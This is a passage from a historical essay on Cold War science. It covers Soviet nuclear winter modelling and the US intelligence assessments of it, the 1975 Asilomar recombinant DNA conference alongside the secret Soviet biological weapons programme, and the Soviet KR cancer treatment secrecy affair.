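The second Soviet group, at the Academy's Institute of Atmospheric Physics, also started from research on Mars. During a Martian dust storm, the dusty air warms while the ground beneath it cools, and Georgi Golitsyn and Alexander Ginzburg argued that smoke would do the same on Earth. Their model was very simple, with one temperature for the air and another for the surface. They took their assumptions about the fires from Crutzen and Birks, but the physics was their own. *The "nuclear winter" theory development in the works of G.S. Golitsyn*, a history Ginzburg published in 2025, cites papers on Martian dust that each man had written in 1973.

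### A patron and borrowed machines

Aleksandrov was a mathematician who had worked on gases and plasmas until 1976, when he was told to take up climatology. Two years later he went to the United States to study climate models and write a version that slow Soviet computers could run. He went back in 1980 and 1982, and the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado let him use its Cray-1. The visits were made under climate exchange agreements that the two governments had signed in 1972, long before nuclear winter was an issue. He brought home two versions of an American climate model, which the Soviet weather service had been unable to get.

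Aleksandrov's patron was Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Academy who directed the Soviet effort to build supercomputers. The CIA thought Velikhov probably heard of nuclear winter at an international conference and saw that it could serve both Soviet computing and Soviet arguments about the arms race. In April 1983 Aleksandrov was in Cambridge, Massachusetts, when the TTAPS group showed its draft to other scientists. By August he had a finished report, printed in English, for a seminar on nuclear war at Erice in Sicily. Such work normally took years in the Soviet Union, where even computer paper was scarce. Velikhov said he also briefed the foreign minister, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff on nuclear winter. Alexander Obukhov, the director of Golitsyn's institute, protected him more quietly, by putting his own name on the first paper.

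The Soviet leadership could use the result abroad. In May 1983 more than 500 Soviet scientists met in Moscow, where Boris Ponomarev, a secretary of the Communist Party's Central Committee, told them it was their duty to disclose "all the truth about the consequences of a nuclear war". He also told them to resist the idea that East and West were equally to blame. Zhukov had set the same condition for peace groups that January. The meeting set up a Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat, chaired by Velikhov. Nuclear winter suited the committee's purposes well because NATO's strategy kept open the option of a limited nuclear strike in Europe, which would be suicidal if 100 megatons could freeze the hemisphere.

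The scientists faced firm limits on what they could say. Sagan asked them for the sizes of dust particles from Soviet nuclear tests, measurements of smoke from large Soviet fires and the nuclear wars they considered likely, but he got none of these. Soviet scientists showed early interest in joint experiments, but apparently officials above them refused. When Goure asked Velikhov at Erice why the Soviet side offered no data of its own, Velikhov answered, "we use your data, we just interpret it our way".

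Secrecy explains much of this borrowing. As Goure points out, Soviet scientists could not use their own government's war scenarios in public. With an American scenario, they could describe the ruin of the northern hemisphere without revealing where Soviet missiles were aimed or how many Soviet deaths the general staff expected. This made publication possible, but the Soviet results could not be an independent check on the amount of smoke, the most uncertain number in the theory.

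### What the American assessments showed

The CIA coordinated its assessment with the Pentagon's intelligence agency and the Department of Energy in December 1984. Goure, who worked for a defence contractor, wrote his two studies for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency. All three reports made much the same complaints: that the Soviet team had little background in climatology, had run American assumptions through an American model, had made serious errors and left them uncorrected, and had announced the result to the world as independent confirmation. Aleksandrov had told Goure that his team of about twenty included no meteorologists.

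The worst error concerned optical depth. Aleksandrov and Stenchikov took the extinction figure from TTAPS and treated it all as absorption. Their cloud therefore absorbed all the light it intercepted, whereas in TTAPS soot absorbed about half and dust about 1%. This tripled the absorption. Michael MacCracken of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, calculated that the error was equivalent to assuming about 1,000 million tons of smoke instead of 225 million. Western scientists repeatedly pointed out the mistake, but no correction appeared until Stenchikov and an East German colleague, P. Carl, published revised runs in 1985.

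| Soviet run | Absorption optical depth | Light from an overhead sun | Average cooling of northern land, first 20 days | Time to return to normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1983, 10,000 megatons | 7 | 0.09% | 15°C | about a year |
| 1984, 100 megatons on cities | 3 | 5% | 15°C | about 90 days |
| 1985, some smoke starting high up | 2.2 | 11% | 10°C | about 70 days |
| 1985, all smoke starting low down | 2.2 | 11% | 8–9°C | about 50 days |

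The light in the third column is calculated from the formula above, and the other figures come from Goure. The first two runs cool equally at first, because ground already reduced to 5% of its sunlight hardly gets colder in the first weeks if it loses the rest. Extra smoke mainly lengthens the winter, since more of it has to fall out before the light returns. The 1985 runs also differed in where the smoke began and how quickly rain removed it, so the corrected optical depth does not explain all of the difference. Even these milder averages included falls of 20 to 40°C over central North America, eastern Europe, Scandinavia and Siberia, so the error had exaggerated the cooling but was not its cause.

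The assessments' strongest evidence concerns political use. Senior Soviet scientists kept quoting the old figures after the correction, including Nikita Moiseyev, the deputy director of the Computing Centre and Stenchikov's superior, in November 1985 and Velikhov in January 1986. Velikhov also wrote the introduction to a book that contained Stenchikov's revised results, but his introduction did not mention them. The CIA adds that foreign scientists sometimes arrived at conferences to find that their Soviet hosts had already drafted the final report, including a statement on nuclear winter. Soviet scientists admitted errors and uncertainties in private but remained categorical in public. Because Moscow publicised the severe results and kept quiet about the milder ones, its endorsement was worthless as evidence.

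Goure's inferences about motive are weaker. He suspected that the error had survived because it served propaganda, and then that Stenchikov and Carl might have corrected it to keep the Computing Centre credible abroad. Both guesses may be right, but if a mistake and its correction both count as signs of propaganda, neither helps to distinguish a propagandist from an ordinary scientist with a bad model and foreign critics. His verdict on the science also changed. In 1985 he wrote that Soviet scientists had made no independent or new contributions. A year later he credited them with three: the first three-dimensional run, an early attempt to model smoke moving with the winds, and an ocean whose temperature could change. He noted that the 1984 attempt to model moving smoke was ahead of similar American work.

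The assessments provide less evidence against the physics than their tone suggests. The CIA said it had reached no judgement on whether the hypothesis was valid. It noted that early work with more complex climate models had given similar results, and that even if the first studies were wrong by a factor of ten, the remaining cooling could still significantly damage crops in some areas. It also conceded that Soviet scientists were not the only ones who overstated their conclusions. The Pentagon told Congress in 1985 that the possibility of climatic effects only strengthened the case for preventing nuclear war. It also complained that the Soviets "mirror back to us our own technical analysis", but repeating the analysis would be a scientific fault only if the analysis was wrong.

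The Soviet model showed that a given amount of smoke would still cool a three-dimensional atmosphere over a responsive ocean. It could not test whether burning cities would produce that much smoke, an amount that the CIA thought could vary by a factor of ten or more. The model's close agreement with TTAPS should have worried people more than it did, because warm oceans ought to have made the winter in the Soviet model milder than the one in TTAPS. Later three-dimensional studies put the cooling at around 10°C. The Moscow results matched or exceeded the TTAPS figures largely because of the absorption error. The real checks came from American groups at Livermore and at the centre in Colorado, whose models reduced the predicted cooling.

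The charge of leakage also had some basis. The CIA believed that Aleksandrov's visits had improved Soviet computer modelling and that the climate models he took home could have practical uses, such as in agriculture. But he had obtained them through an official exchange, and the CIA gave no example of a military secret lost. One-sided restraint did not follow either. The CIA expected no change in Soviet weapons programmes, partly because Soviet leaders saw no change in American ones. It also noted that prevailing winds might bring smoke to the Soviet Union sooner than to the United States and make the Soviet winter somewhat worse. A Soviet general who believed the theory therefore had at least as much reason as an American one to avoid burning cities.

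### Publicity abroad and at home

The Soviet government told foreigners much more about nuclear winter than it told its own people. Aleksandrov and Stenchikov's report came out first in English. A shorter Russian version appeared in a mathematics journal in 1984, but Soviet articles kept citing the report by its English title. When an international workshop on the subject met in Leningrad in May 1984, the news agency TASS covered it at length in English, but neither *Pravda* nor *Izvestiya* mentioned it.

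The Soviet press gave nuclear winter some coverage. *Pravda* described the Washington conference of 1983, *Izvestiya* ran a long article in July 1984, and Moiseyev and Velikhov later wrote for the *Literary Gazette*. Ginzburg's bibliography also lists articles by Golitsyn in two popular science magazines. But for most of the public, references were few and brief. Goure suggests a reason, citing a warning in a Soviet civil defence journal of July 1984 that too much talk of the consequences of nuclear war could "morally disarm our people before the aggressor". Civil defence manuals taught citizens to survive a nuclear attack but did not mention the possibility of a nuclear winter.

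Soviet scientists could disagree about nuclear winter more freely than the public could read about their disagreements. In August 1984 a group of Americans, four of them from Livermore, met 27 Soviet scientists in Moscow. The meeting followed from an agreement that Velikhov had signed at Erice with Edward Teller, the American physicist who championed the hydrogen bomb and doubted nuclear winter. Mikhail Budyko, a leading Soviet climatologist, told the meeting that small changes in a model could produce large changes in its results, that too much work had been duplicated and that the subject needed independent methods. Kirill Kondratyev, a specialist in atmospheric particles, suggested that Aleksandrov and his allies had claimed far more than their limited work could support. Neither man was contradicting the official view that nuclear war would be a disaster, which made it safer to question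 the calculations.

The Soviet state therefore permitted this research, and it allowed more than the American assessments implied. In 1984 the CIA thought the prospects for original Soviet data were poor. Yet by 1988 Soviet scientists were making their own measurements of the kind critics had accused them of borrowing. Ginzburg's bibliography lists ten papers from a single issue that year of the Academy's journal of atmospheric physics, most of them on the optical and physical properties of smoke. These papers would have been of little use to the propaganda campaign, since they appeared in Russian five years after it began.

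### Did the KGB invent it?

Sergei Tretyakov, a Russian intelligence officer who defected to the United States in 2000, told the journalist Pete Earley that the KGB had created the nuclear winter story to stop NATO from deploying its new missiles in Western Europe. By his account, published in Earley's 2008 book *Comrade J*, the effort began in 1979 and relied on a false report by Soviet scientists. He said the KGB passed the report's contents to Western peace groups and to the journal *Ambio*.

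The dates count against his claim. Ginzburg's bibliography includes two American military reports from 1952 on the effects of "superweapons" on the world's climate, and a 1966 study of nuclear war and climate that E. S. Batten wrote for the RAND Corporation, a think tank close to the US Air Force. Batten later helped to document the climate model that Aleksandrov borrowed. None of this early work described nuclear winter, because researchers recognized the decisive role of smoke only later, but it shows that Americans could raise the question of nuclear war's effect on climate without the KGB.

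The Soviet Union was behind in research on smoke from nuclear fires. Its civil defence manuals of 1973 to 1982 either treated the smoke as a local nuisance or did not mention it. In April 1983, more than 200 members of the Academy signed an appeal against American missile defence that did not mention climate. At the Moscow conference in May, only Golitsyn devoted a paper to the subject, and he said that the numerical models it required did not yet exist anywhere. This record casts doubt on the claim that the KGB had been promoting a Soviet theory since 1979, because the Soviet scientists whose job was to publicise such a theory seem not to have known of one.

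Tretyakov's story also conflicts with the other accusation. The CIA, which had questioned a defector familiar with the Soviet researchers, concluded that their work derived "almost entirely from US ideas, data, and models". Soviet scientists can hardly have invented the theory if they copied it from Americans. Both accounts might be true if the Soviets had planted data with the Americans, but the Americans complained that they could not get any Soviet data. The KGB may well have promoted the theory once it existed, as the Soviet press was doing openly.

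### The international study and a disappearance

The Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE), part of an international council of scientific unions, organised the broadest review of the period. Its project on the environmental consequences of nuclear war, ENUWAR, held workshops in Leningrad, Paris, Toronto and Essex and presented its results in Washington in September 1985. Soviet scientists took part throughout, so the review also tested whether they could get their most extreme claims into an international report.

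Yuri Svirezhev of the Computing Centre wrote a study, 267 pages long in English, that relied on the uncorrected temperatures of 1983. In one version, the forest fires covered four million square kilometres, eight times the area that TTAPS had assumed. He predicted that a war in July would kill all vegetation north of the equator. Western scientists criticised the paper so heavily that the SCOPE committee gave it only minor consideration. The Computing Centre published it unchanged, and Svirezhev handed it out at the Washington meeting.

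Even without his help, the SCOPE report warned of mass starvation across the northern hemisphere and central Africa, both because of the changed climate and because war would destroy the transport and supplies on which farming depends. That conclusion does not need a temperature drop of 40°C. In 1988 Mir, a Moscow publisher, issued a book in Russian with the same title as the physics volume. By then Soviet and American scientists were writing together. Golitsyn reviewed the evidence with MacCracken for the World Meteorological Organization in 1987 and published an article with Turco the following year. A critic who believed that the Soviet side was only repeating propaganda would have to explain why MacCracken, a climate scientist at the weapons laboratory, was willing to write with Golitsyn.

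Aleksandrov did not see the report. He disappeared in Madrid on 31 March 1985, and nobody has established what happened to him. The Soviet authorities seem to have been unsure whether to mention him. The book that Velikhov edited that year left his name out of every discussion and reference, though Stenchikov and Carl cited him in their English study. In December Moiseyev told the *Literary Gazette* that Aleksandrov was irreplaceable and hinted, without giving evidence, that Western agencies had removed him because he was bringing the truth about nuclear winter to the world. Others have suspected the KGB or a defection, with no better proof. The disappearance damaged the Soviet campaign abroad, because Aleksandrov had the best contacts among American scientists, but it does not show who directed his research or whether his results were right.

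### The science since the Cold War

Research on nuclear winter almost stopped when the Cold War ended. It revived in 2007, when an American group calculated the effects of a much smaller nuclear war between India and Pakistan. Scouras and colleagues, who reviewed studies up to 2020, found that most of the newer ones still predict global climatic effects. A group at Los Alamos, the other main American weapons laboratory, instead found negligible effects. Much of the disagreement is about how much fuel would burn, how much soot it would produce, and whether the soot would rise too high for rain to wash it out. No experiment can test these estimates at the scale of a hundred burning cities. Scouras and colleagues consider nuclear winter potentially the most severe consequence of nuclear war, but regard the science as still unresolved.

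The US National Academies returned to the subject in 2025, in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, and again found large uncertainties in the sequence of steps from explosion to climate effects. A United Nations scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war is due to report in 2027. Better computers have made the later steps easier to calculate than they were on the BESM-6, but they cannot replace missing measurements of what burns in a modern city and how high its smoke would rise.

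The charge of serving Moscow has also returned. In 2025 Estonia's foreign intelligence service claimed that Russia was planning to revive nuclear winter as an influence operation. Russian scientists are writing about it again. Ginzburg published an article on nuclear winter and responsible nuclear policy in 2023, and his history of Golitsyn's work in 2025. But he has been publishing on the subject for more than forty years and would probably have written such articles with or without a plan in Moscow. If the plan exists, it is to amplify work that scientists like him were already doing. Russia also voted against the UN panel, as did Britain and France. The vote does not refute the Estonian claim, because a covert campaign would not need the panel, but it is hard to see why a government eager to spread the theory would oppose an official inquiry into it.

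## What did the recombinant DNA debate bring into the open, and what stayed hidden?

Biologists who warned about recombinant DNA in the 1970s were seldom accused of helping Moscow. At a four-day meeting in California, they discussed the danger with Soviet colleagues in front of reporters and agreed on safety measures. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was building a secret programme to make weapons with the same technique, and its scientists said nothing in California that hinted at it to the Americans.

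### The feared accident

To make recombinant DNA, biologists use enzymes to cut DNA from two organisms, then join the pieces. One piece is usually a vector, such as a virus or a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own), which carries the other piece into a living cell. A bacterium that takes up the joined DNA passes it on whenever it divides. Drug companies now make insulin this way. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*. Ordinary strains of it live in the human gut, so a laboratory strain with a dangerous new gene might infect the people who worked with it and spread from them to others. Unlike a chemical spill, which gets weaker as it spreads, bacteria multiply. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025) quotes the biologist Sydney Brenner's warning that in this field "accidents are self-replicating and could also be contagious".

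The alarm began in June 1971, when Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory telephoned Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, to ask why he planned to put DNA from a virus called SV40 into *E. coli*. SV40 could make hamster cells grow uncontrollably, and some biologists feared that it caused cancer in people. Berg's student Janet Mertz had gone to Cold Spring Harbor that month for Pollack's course. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, she had by then isolated a plasmid for the work and shown that she could put it back into *E. coli*. Berg dismissed the worry but dropped the experiment a few months later (Cobb 2025, *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*).

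That summer Berg described his plans at a NATO-sponsored school in Erice, the Sicilian town where Aleksandrov would present his nuclear winter calculations twelve years later. About eighty people argued until midnight. The young Europeans wanted to talk about human engineering and the control of behaviour, while Berg would have preferred to discuss health hazards. When biologists met in 1975 to settle the matter, they mainly discussed health hazards.

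In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists around the world to join them in putting off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new toxin genes, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids. The eleven signatories were members of a US National Academy of Sciences committee and included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had done much to invent the recombinant DNA technique.

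### Asilomar

The pause lasted until the conference at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants, including 51 from research bodies outside the United States and 21 journalists. Two American government agencies funded the conference, including the travel and living costs of many of the foreign participants. The organisers did not ask governments to send official representatives.

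Asilomar was much more open than Pugwash, which kept reporters out and tried to produce statements everyone could accept. The biologists at Asilomar argued in front of the press, recorded the sessions and voted by show of hands. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, had signed the call for a pause, but at the conference he shouted that nobody could even measure the risks. Alexander Capron, a lawyer who attended, recalls in Connecticut Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that the participants were mostly excited about the work. The legal experts warned them that less sympathetic outsiders would regulate them if they did not regulate themselves.

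The participants agreed that most of the research could resume if the strictness of containment matched the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment.

| Level of risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
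| Low | Cloning DNA from cold-blooded vertebrates | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | Cloning uncharacterised fragments of primate DNA | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, hosts and vectors that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Making the more virulent human pathogens resistant to further antibiotics | Air locks, showers, treatment of exhaust air and waste, hosts and vectors tested to grow only in the laboratory |

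They deferred some experiments altogether: cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning DNA containing toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of a culture that could make a harmful product.

The scheme relied on two kinds of barrier. Physical barriers keep organisms inside the room, and biological ones, such as a weakened strain of *E. coli*, stop any that escape from surviving. If the barriers fail independently, their effects multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that one bacterium in a million gets out and that one in 100 million of the weakened strain can survive outside. Ten litres of culture may hold about 10^13 bacteria, so the expected number of survivors is

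10^13 × 10^(−6) × 10^(−8) = 0.1.

Ten millilitres would give 0.0001. With a hardy strain that always survived, the ten-litre culture would give ten million. So Berg and his co-organisers expected weakened strains to improve safety "by many orders of magnitude".

These precautions offer no protection against someone who wants the organism to survive. A weapons designer would choose a hardy strain, grow it in bulk and release it on purpose. The experiments that Asilomar deferred, on dangerous pathogens and toxin genes, were also the ones such a designer would most want to do.

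### Why hardly anyone called it disloyal

The press admired the 1974 letter. Time described the call by David Baltimore, a microbiologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who signed it, as "an act of bold leadership". Relations with Moscow were fairly good that year, which must have helped. The hazard also threatened laboratory workers and their neighbours first, and it was the same in Moscow as in Boston.

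Shared danger does not fully explain why recombinant DNA researchers escaped the charge of serving a rival power, because nuclear winter would also have harmed both sides and the scientists who studied it still faced that charge. The bigger difference is that Americans who took nuclear winter seriously had a reason to give up weapons their government wanted. Nobody's defence plans depended on recombinant DNA, so laboratory precautions took nothing away from the military. President Nixon had ended the American programme of offensive biological weapons in November 1969, before the technique existed, and in 1975 the technique still had no practical use.

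The biologists also didn't ask for much restraint. The pause lasted seven months, and most of the work then went ahead. Everyone expected the work to eventually benefit medicine, agriculture and industry, and the precautions turned out to be compatible with those benefits. Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that the local rules that followed in the Boston area enabled the biotechnology industry to operate and did not hinder research.

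Greed was the accusation that could have hurt the organisers. A few weeks before the conference, Berg was horrified to discover that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco had quietly applied for a patent on a key technique. Cobb thinks that if this had come out in time, the whole attempt at self-regulation would have looked like a way of getting rich.

### The question the conference left out

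The organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda, and discussing them could have brought in the rivalry with Moscow. Three months later, Baltimore (1975) explained in a letter to Fred Iklé, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, that the organisers had been "more concerned about the potential public health consequences of current research". He also wrote that the potential for new agents of biological warfare was inherent in the technology.

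Historians have been less willing to treat the omission as a matter of priorities. In *Spineless. Again*, Wain-Hobson quotes an email from Susan Wright, who has written a history of the early politics of gene cloning. Wright thinks the conference existed to support an earlier decision that the National Institutes of Health, the main funder of the research, would develop voluntary controls, and that Berg and his colleagues therefore had to exclude the most basic questions about military, industrial and medical uses. Wright's explanation and Baltimore's can both be true. The scientists may have left weapons to others both because they were worried about infections in their own laboratories and because they wanted to keep control of the remedy.

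The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It came into effect on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). Baltimore asked Iklé whether the United States read the convention's first article as covering recombinant DNA made for weapons, and whether other signatories might read it differently. The article already seemed to cover such DNA, since it bans agents that have no peaceful justification "whatever their origin or method of production".

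The agency replied, and in October Meselson (1975), a Harvard biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, asked for another copy because he had mislaid his. The following March Meselson (1976) sent the correspondence to a consultant on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Meselson was certain that the Convention prohibited such uses but thought an explicit official statement would help. That year the United States made a statement on recombinant DNA at the disarmament conference in Geneva. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, whose 1970 speech the Americans had cited there, was puzzled that anyone needed the statement. Lederberg (1976) asked the American ambassador whether there had been any tangible hint of doubt about the Convention's meaning, and supposed that excited people "may need redundant reassurances".

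Lederberg was right about the Convention's text. In 1980 the first conference to review the Convention, in which the Soviet Union took part, agreed that the article was broad enough to cover recent scientific developments. But a government can accept the ordinary meaning of a treaty and secretly break it, so learning how other signatories would interpret the Convention, as Baltimore had asked, could not establish whether they would obey it. Iklé had conceded to the Senate, in *Statement by the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)*, that the Convention could be verified only to a limited extent.

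### How Soviet biology recovered

A photograph from the Asilomar conference shows the chief of the Soviet delegation, whose name is spelled "Bayov" in the National Library of Medicine's caption. He was almost certainly the academician Aleksandr Baev. In 1972 Baev had helped set up the first Soviet laboratory for molecular biology and the genetics of microorganisms, at Pushchino near Moscow.

Soviet biologists were far behind, because the agronomist Trofim Lysenko had kept genetics suppressed until 1964. Some geneticists had kept working under false pretences in physics and chemistry institutes, whose directors opposed Lysenko. The Institute of Molecular Genetics, later a leading research centre, grew out of an institute of atomic energy, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). But Lysenko's followers still held senior posts,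 and in the early 1970s most Soviet microbiologists did not understand molecular biology. Baev followed the field through Western journals. He recalled that a 1969 *Nature* paper on isolating a group of bacterial genes, and news of American funding for genetics, persuaded him that something bigger was coming.

The new field's patron was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who became a full member of the Academy of Sciences in 1970, in his mid-thirties. He was one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, and also advised the commission that oversaw the arms industry. Zilinskas believes that Ovchinnikov feared a widening gap with the West and saw weapons as the quickest way to get money. He reportedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The remark may be apocryphal, but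 nearly all former weapons scientists agree that he was the most influential person in winning political support for the programme. Several thought that he had no personal interest in weapons research.

Velikhov later protected nuclear winter research in the same way, by persuading the leadership that the science served the state. His scientists published and travelled because they needed a foreign audience to be useful, whereas the military part of Ovchinnikov's project was useful only as long as foreigners did not know about it.

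The organisers at Asilomar urged scientists everywhere to follow their proposals until national bodies wrote their own codes. Later in the decade, the Soviet Union adopted guidelines for recombinant DNA that were apparently much like the American ones, though historians have written far less about them. Published rules could govern only laboratories that the state acknowledged.

### The hidden programme

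The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, using pathogens found in nature. By the late 1960s that work was going badly. Sometime between 1969 and 1971, just as the United States was destroying its own biological weapons, the Soviet leadership decided to start again with genetic engineering, to create bacteria and viruses better suited to war than natural strains. The Soviet Union continued this work after signing the Biological Weapons Convention.

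Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian laboratories and factories. Biotechnology and pharmaceutical enterprises made good cover because they needed much of the same equipment as weapons work. A programme code-named Ferment developed weapons against people, and another, Ekology, developed them against animals and plants. *Nuclear blindness*, an overview from 1999, estimates that Biopreparat cost at least 1.5 billion roubles in its first fifteen years, and that the defence ministry's own biological facilities probably employed another 15,000 people.

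American openness did not reassure the Soviet side. Foreign journalists watched the destruction of the American weapons, and in August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a team through former weapons buildings that were being converted into cancer laboratories. He complained the visit was superficial. The KGB told scientists in the secret Soviet laboratories that the Americans were still developing biological weapons. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officials must have known this was false, but their subordinates may have believed it.

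Even accidents of the kind that worried the biologists at Asilomar were only partly public. In the early 1970s, smallpox virus escaped during a weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea. The wind carried it to a research ship, where it infected a scientist, and several people died in the ship's home port. The Soviet government kept the cause secret, as it later did with the 1979 anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk. A frank Soviet account of how pathogens escape would have been among the most useful contributions at Asilomar, but no delegate could have given one.

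The programme's existence is much better established than its origins. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had violated the Convention, although Russian officials under Vladimir Putin have again called it purely defensive. The documents are still classified, and most of what outsiders know comes from scientists in the civilian part, who did not have clearance to follow decisions at the top. Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected in 1989, described a memorandum in which Ovchinnikov proposed the programme, but he had never read it and relied on what friends told him. The director of Ovchinnikov's former institute has confirmed part of the story, praising Ovchinnikov for securing three secret decrees, the first in 1973. The director has also named the institute as one of five in the Academy that carried them out, but describes the purpose as biosecurity.

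### What the delegates knew

Cobb states that the "affable members of the Soviet delegation" at Asilomar were involved in the weapons programme, but he gives no evidence in that passage. The claim is plausible because the Academy supplied several of the institutes, the country had few molecular biologists, and the head of a new genetics laboratory would probably have had some idea why the government had become so generous. But involvement could mean anything from planning a weapon to sitting on a committee or accepting money for basic research, and the programme kept even its managers ignorant of much of its work. Given his position, Baev probably knew something, but his position does not show how much he knew in February 1975, and it shows even less about what his colleagues knew.

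The Soviet scientists' behaviour at the conference could not show whether their country had a biological weapons programme. Any delegation would have come to California to learn the technique and would have agreed that laboratories should be safe, and one from a country with a weapons programme would have had at least as much reason to learn. The likelihood ratio was therefore about 1, and an American who watched the Soviet scientists for four days should have left with the same opinion about Soviet weapons that he brought. This would be true even if the scientists were sincere, since a biologist can honestly want to prevent infections in a laboratory whose products are meant to cause them elsewhere.

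Had the Soviet biological weapons programme been known, a critic of Asilomar could have fairly argued that the meeting risked helping it. American agencies paid many foreigners' expenses, scientists described their latest methods, and the participants promised to make improved strains freely available. The damage was probably small, because Moscow had decided on the programme years earlier, the methods were appearing in journals, and the improved strains were designed to die outside the laboratory. Still, the accusation would have been better founded than it was against the nuclear freeze campaign, yet almost nobody made it. Accusers were responding to threats to American weapons, so their silence was a poor guide to what the Soviet Union was doing.

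Cobb argues that Meselson, who was not at Asilomar, would have helped the meeting understand the weapons threat. He might have pressed the Americans to put their question to Iklé sooner. But Soviet delegates would presumably have answered any question about weapons by pointing to the Convention, and the exchange might have spoiled the meeting's easy atmosphere without revealing anything.

### Fifty years later

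In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar for the anniversary of the 1975 conference. This time the organisers put biological weapons on the agenda, and Chinese scientists, absent in 1975, took part. Richard Roberts, a Nobel laureate who had attended the first conference, thought it "was really good" but found the 2025 meeting too diffuse. The participants published 27 separate appeals rather than attempt a single statement, and each appeal had the support of at least a tenth of those present.

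Several speakers doubted that anyone could repeat the 1975 conference. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told NPR (in a report republished by Connecticut Public) that very few people did such work in 1975, so a meeting of experts could more or less control it. The tools are now cheap and widespread. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that the conference's legacy is the model of scientists governing themselves, not the particular rules they wrote. That model depends on having scientists in the room who can speak for the work that matters, but in 1975 the Soviet delegates could speak only for the public part of their country's biology.

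The 2025 participants readily agreed to condemn biological weapons. Christine Parthemore, who runs the Council on Strategic Risks, an American security institute, said that it matters when such a group reaffirms "that biology must not be weaponized for harm". Such a statement may well strengthen the conviction of those who sign it. But the Soviet government had signed a treaty to the same effect, and its scientists could easily have signed an appeal too.

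## Which scientists were silenced, and what set their cases apart?

The Soviet biologists who attended Asilomar went back to their laboratories. In late 1946, Vasily Parin, the chief administrator of the Soviet Academy of Medical Sciences, had also toured the United States as a guest of American scientists. A few days after he came home, officials accused him of giving away a state secret. In February 1947 the police arrested him as an American spy, and he was sentenced to 25 years in the labour camps.

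### A cancer treatment becomes a state secret

The secret was a treatment called KR, after Nina Klyueva and Grigory Roskin, the married couple who developed it. Krementsov's *Trypanosoma cruzi, cancer and the Cold War* describes the first experiment, which Roskin published in 1931. He took 45 mice with tumours and infected them with the parasite that causes Chagas disease. The tumours vanished in 30 of the mice and shrank in the other 15, while 45 uninfected mice all died of their tumours. The infection eventually killed the treated mice too, so Roskin turned to extracts of the parasite. In early 1946 Klyueva reported good results in 18 patients with inoperable tumours.

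Although none of this was risk research, the affair is a good test of how a state treats leakage, because the Soviet side did hand over unpublished work, after asking for permission. Abramkina (2025), in *The 'KR' case*, traces the requests through party and government archives. The American ambassador, Walter Bedell Smith, visited the laboratory in June 1946 and offered American equipment in return for Soviet ideas. The health minister, Georgy Miterev, had cleared the visit with two deputy foreign ministers, and he asked the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, how to answer. In November Molotov asked whether the Americans could have the material. Miterev was on leave, so his deputy sent Stalin a coded telegram, but it did not arrive in time. The deputy then agreed by telephone, provided that the manuscript left out the method of manufacture. Parin handed over the manuscript and samples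 on 27 November.

Several officials had approved the exchange, but Stalin had not. In June 1947 the health ministry held an "honour court", a public shaming that Stalin's chief ideologist, Andrei Zhdanov, had organised. It condemned Klyueva and Roskin for unpatriotic behaviour. Miterev, who had already lost his post as minister, told the court that he had wanted equipment to speed up the work. The party sent its branches a secret letter about the affair, and 1,562 officials heard it read in Moscow in July. Many of them asked why nobody had punished the minister properly. In August another honour court tried Miterev and reprimanded him.

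The state wanted the research to continue. It built Klyueva and Roskin a large institute and classified their work as top secret. When a Soviet ship sailed to Brazil to observe an eclipse, the ship's doctor had orders to catch armadillos and collect fresh parasites from them. Krementsov thinks the leadership valued KR as a symbolic counterweight to the American monopoly on the atomic bomb.

Secrecy harmed the science. American groups tried to repeat the Soviet results with different parasite strains and tumours, and got contradictory answers. One group complained in 1948 that it had never received detailed information about the methods. By 1950 the Americans had given up, partly because they had cheaper and more promising substances to test. Moscow stopped its programme a year later. Klyueva and Roskin finally published their data in 1957, and the party dropped all the charges in October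 1959. Krementsov reports that French and Soviet firms then sold versions of the drug, but Abramkina says it never reached clinical trials. Neither account suggests that the drug became an important treatment, and open research might have shown ten years sooner that it would not.

### Genetics and physics

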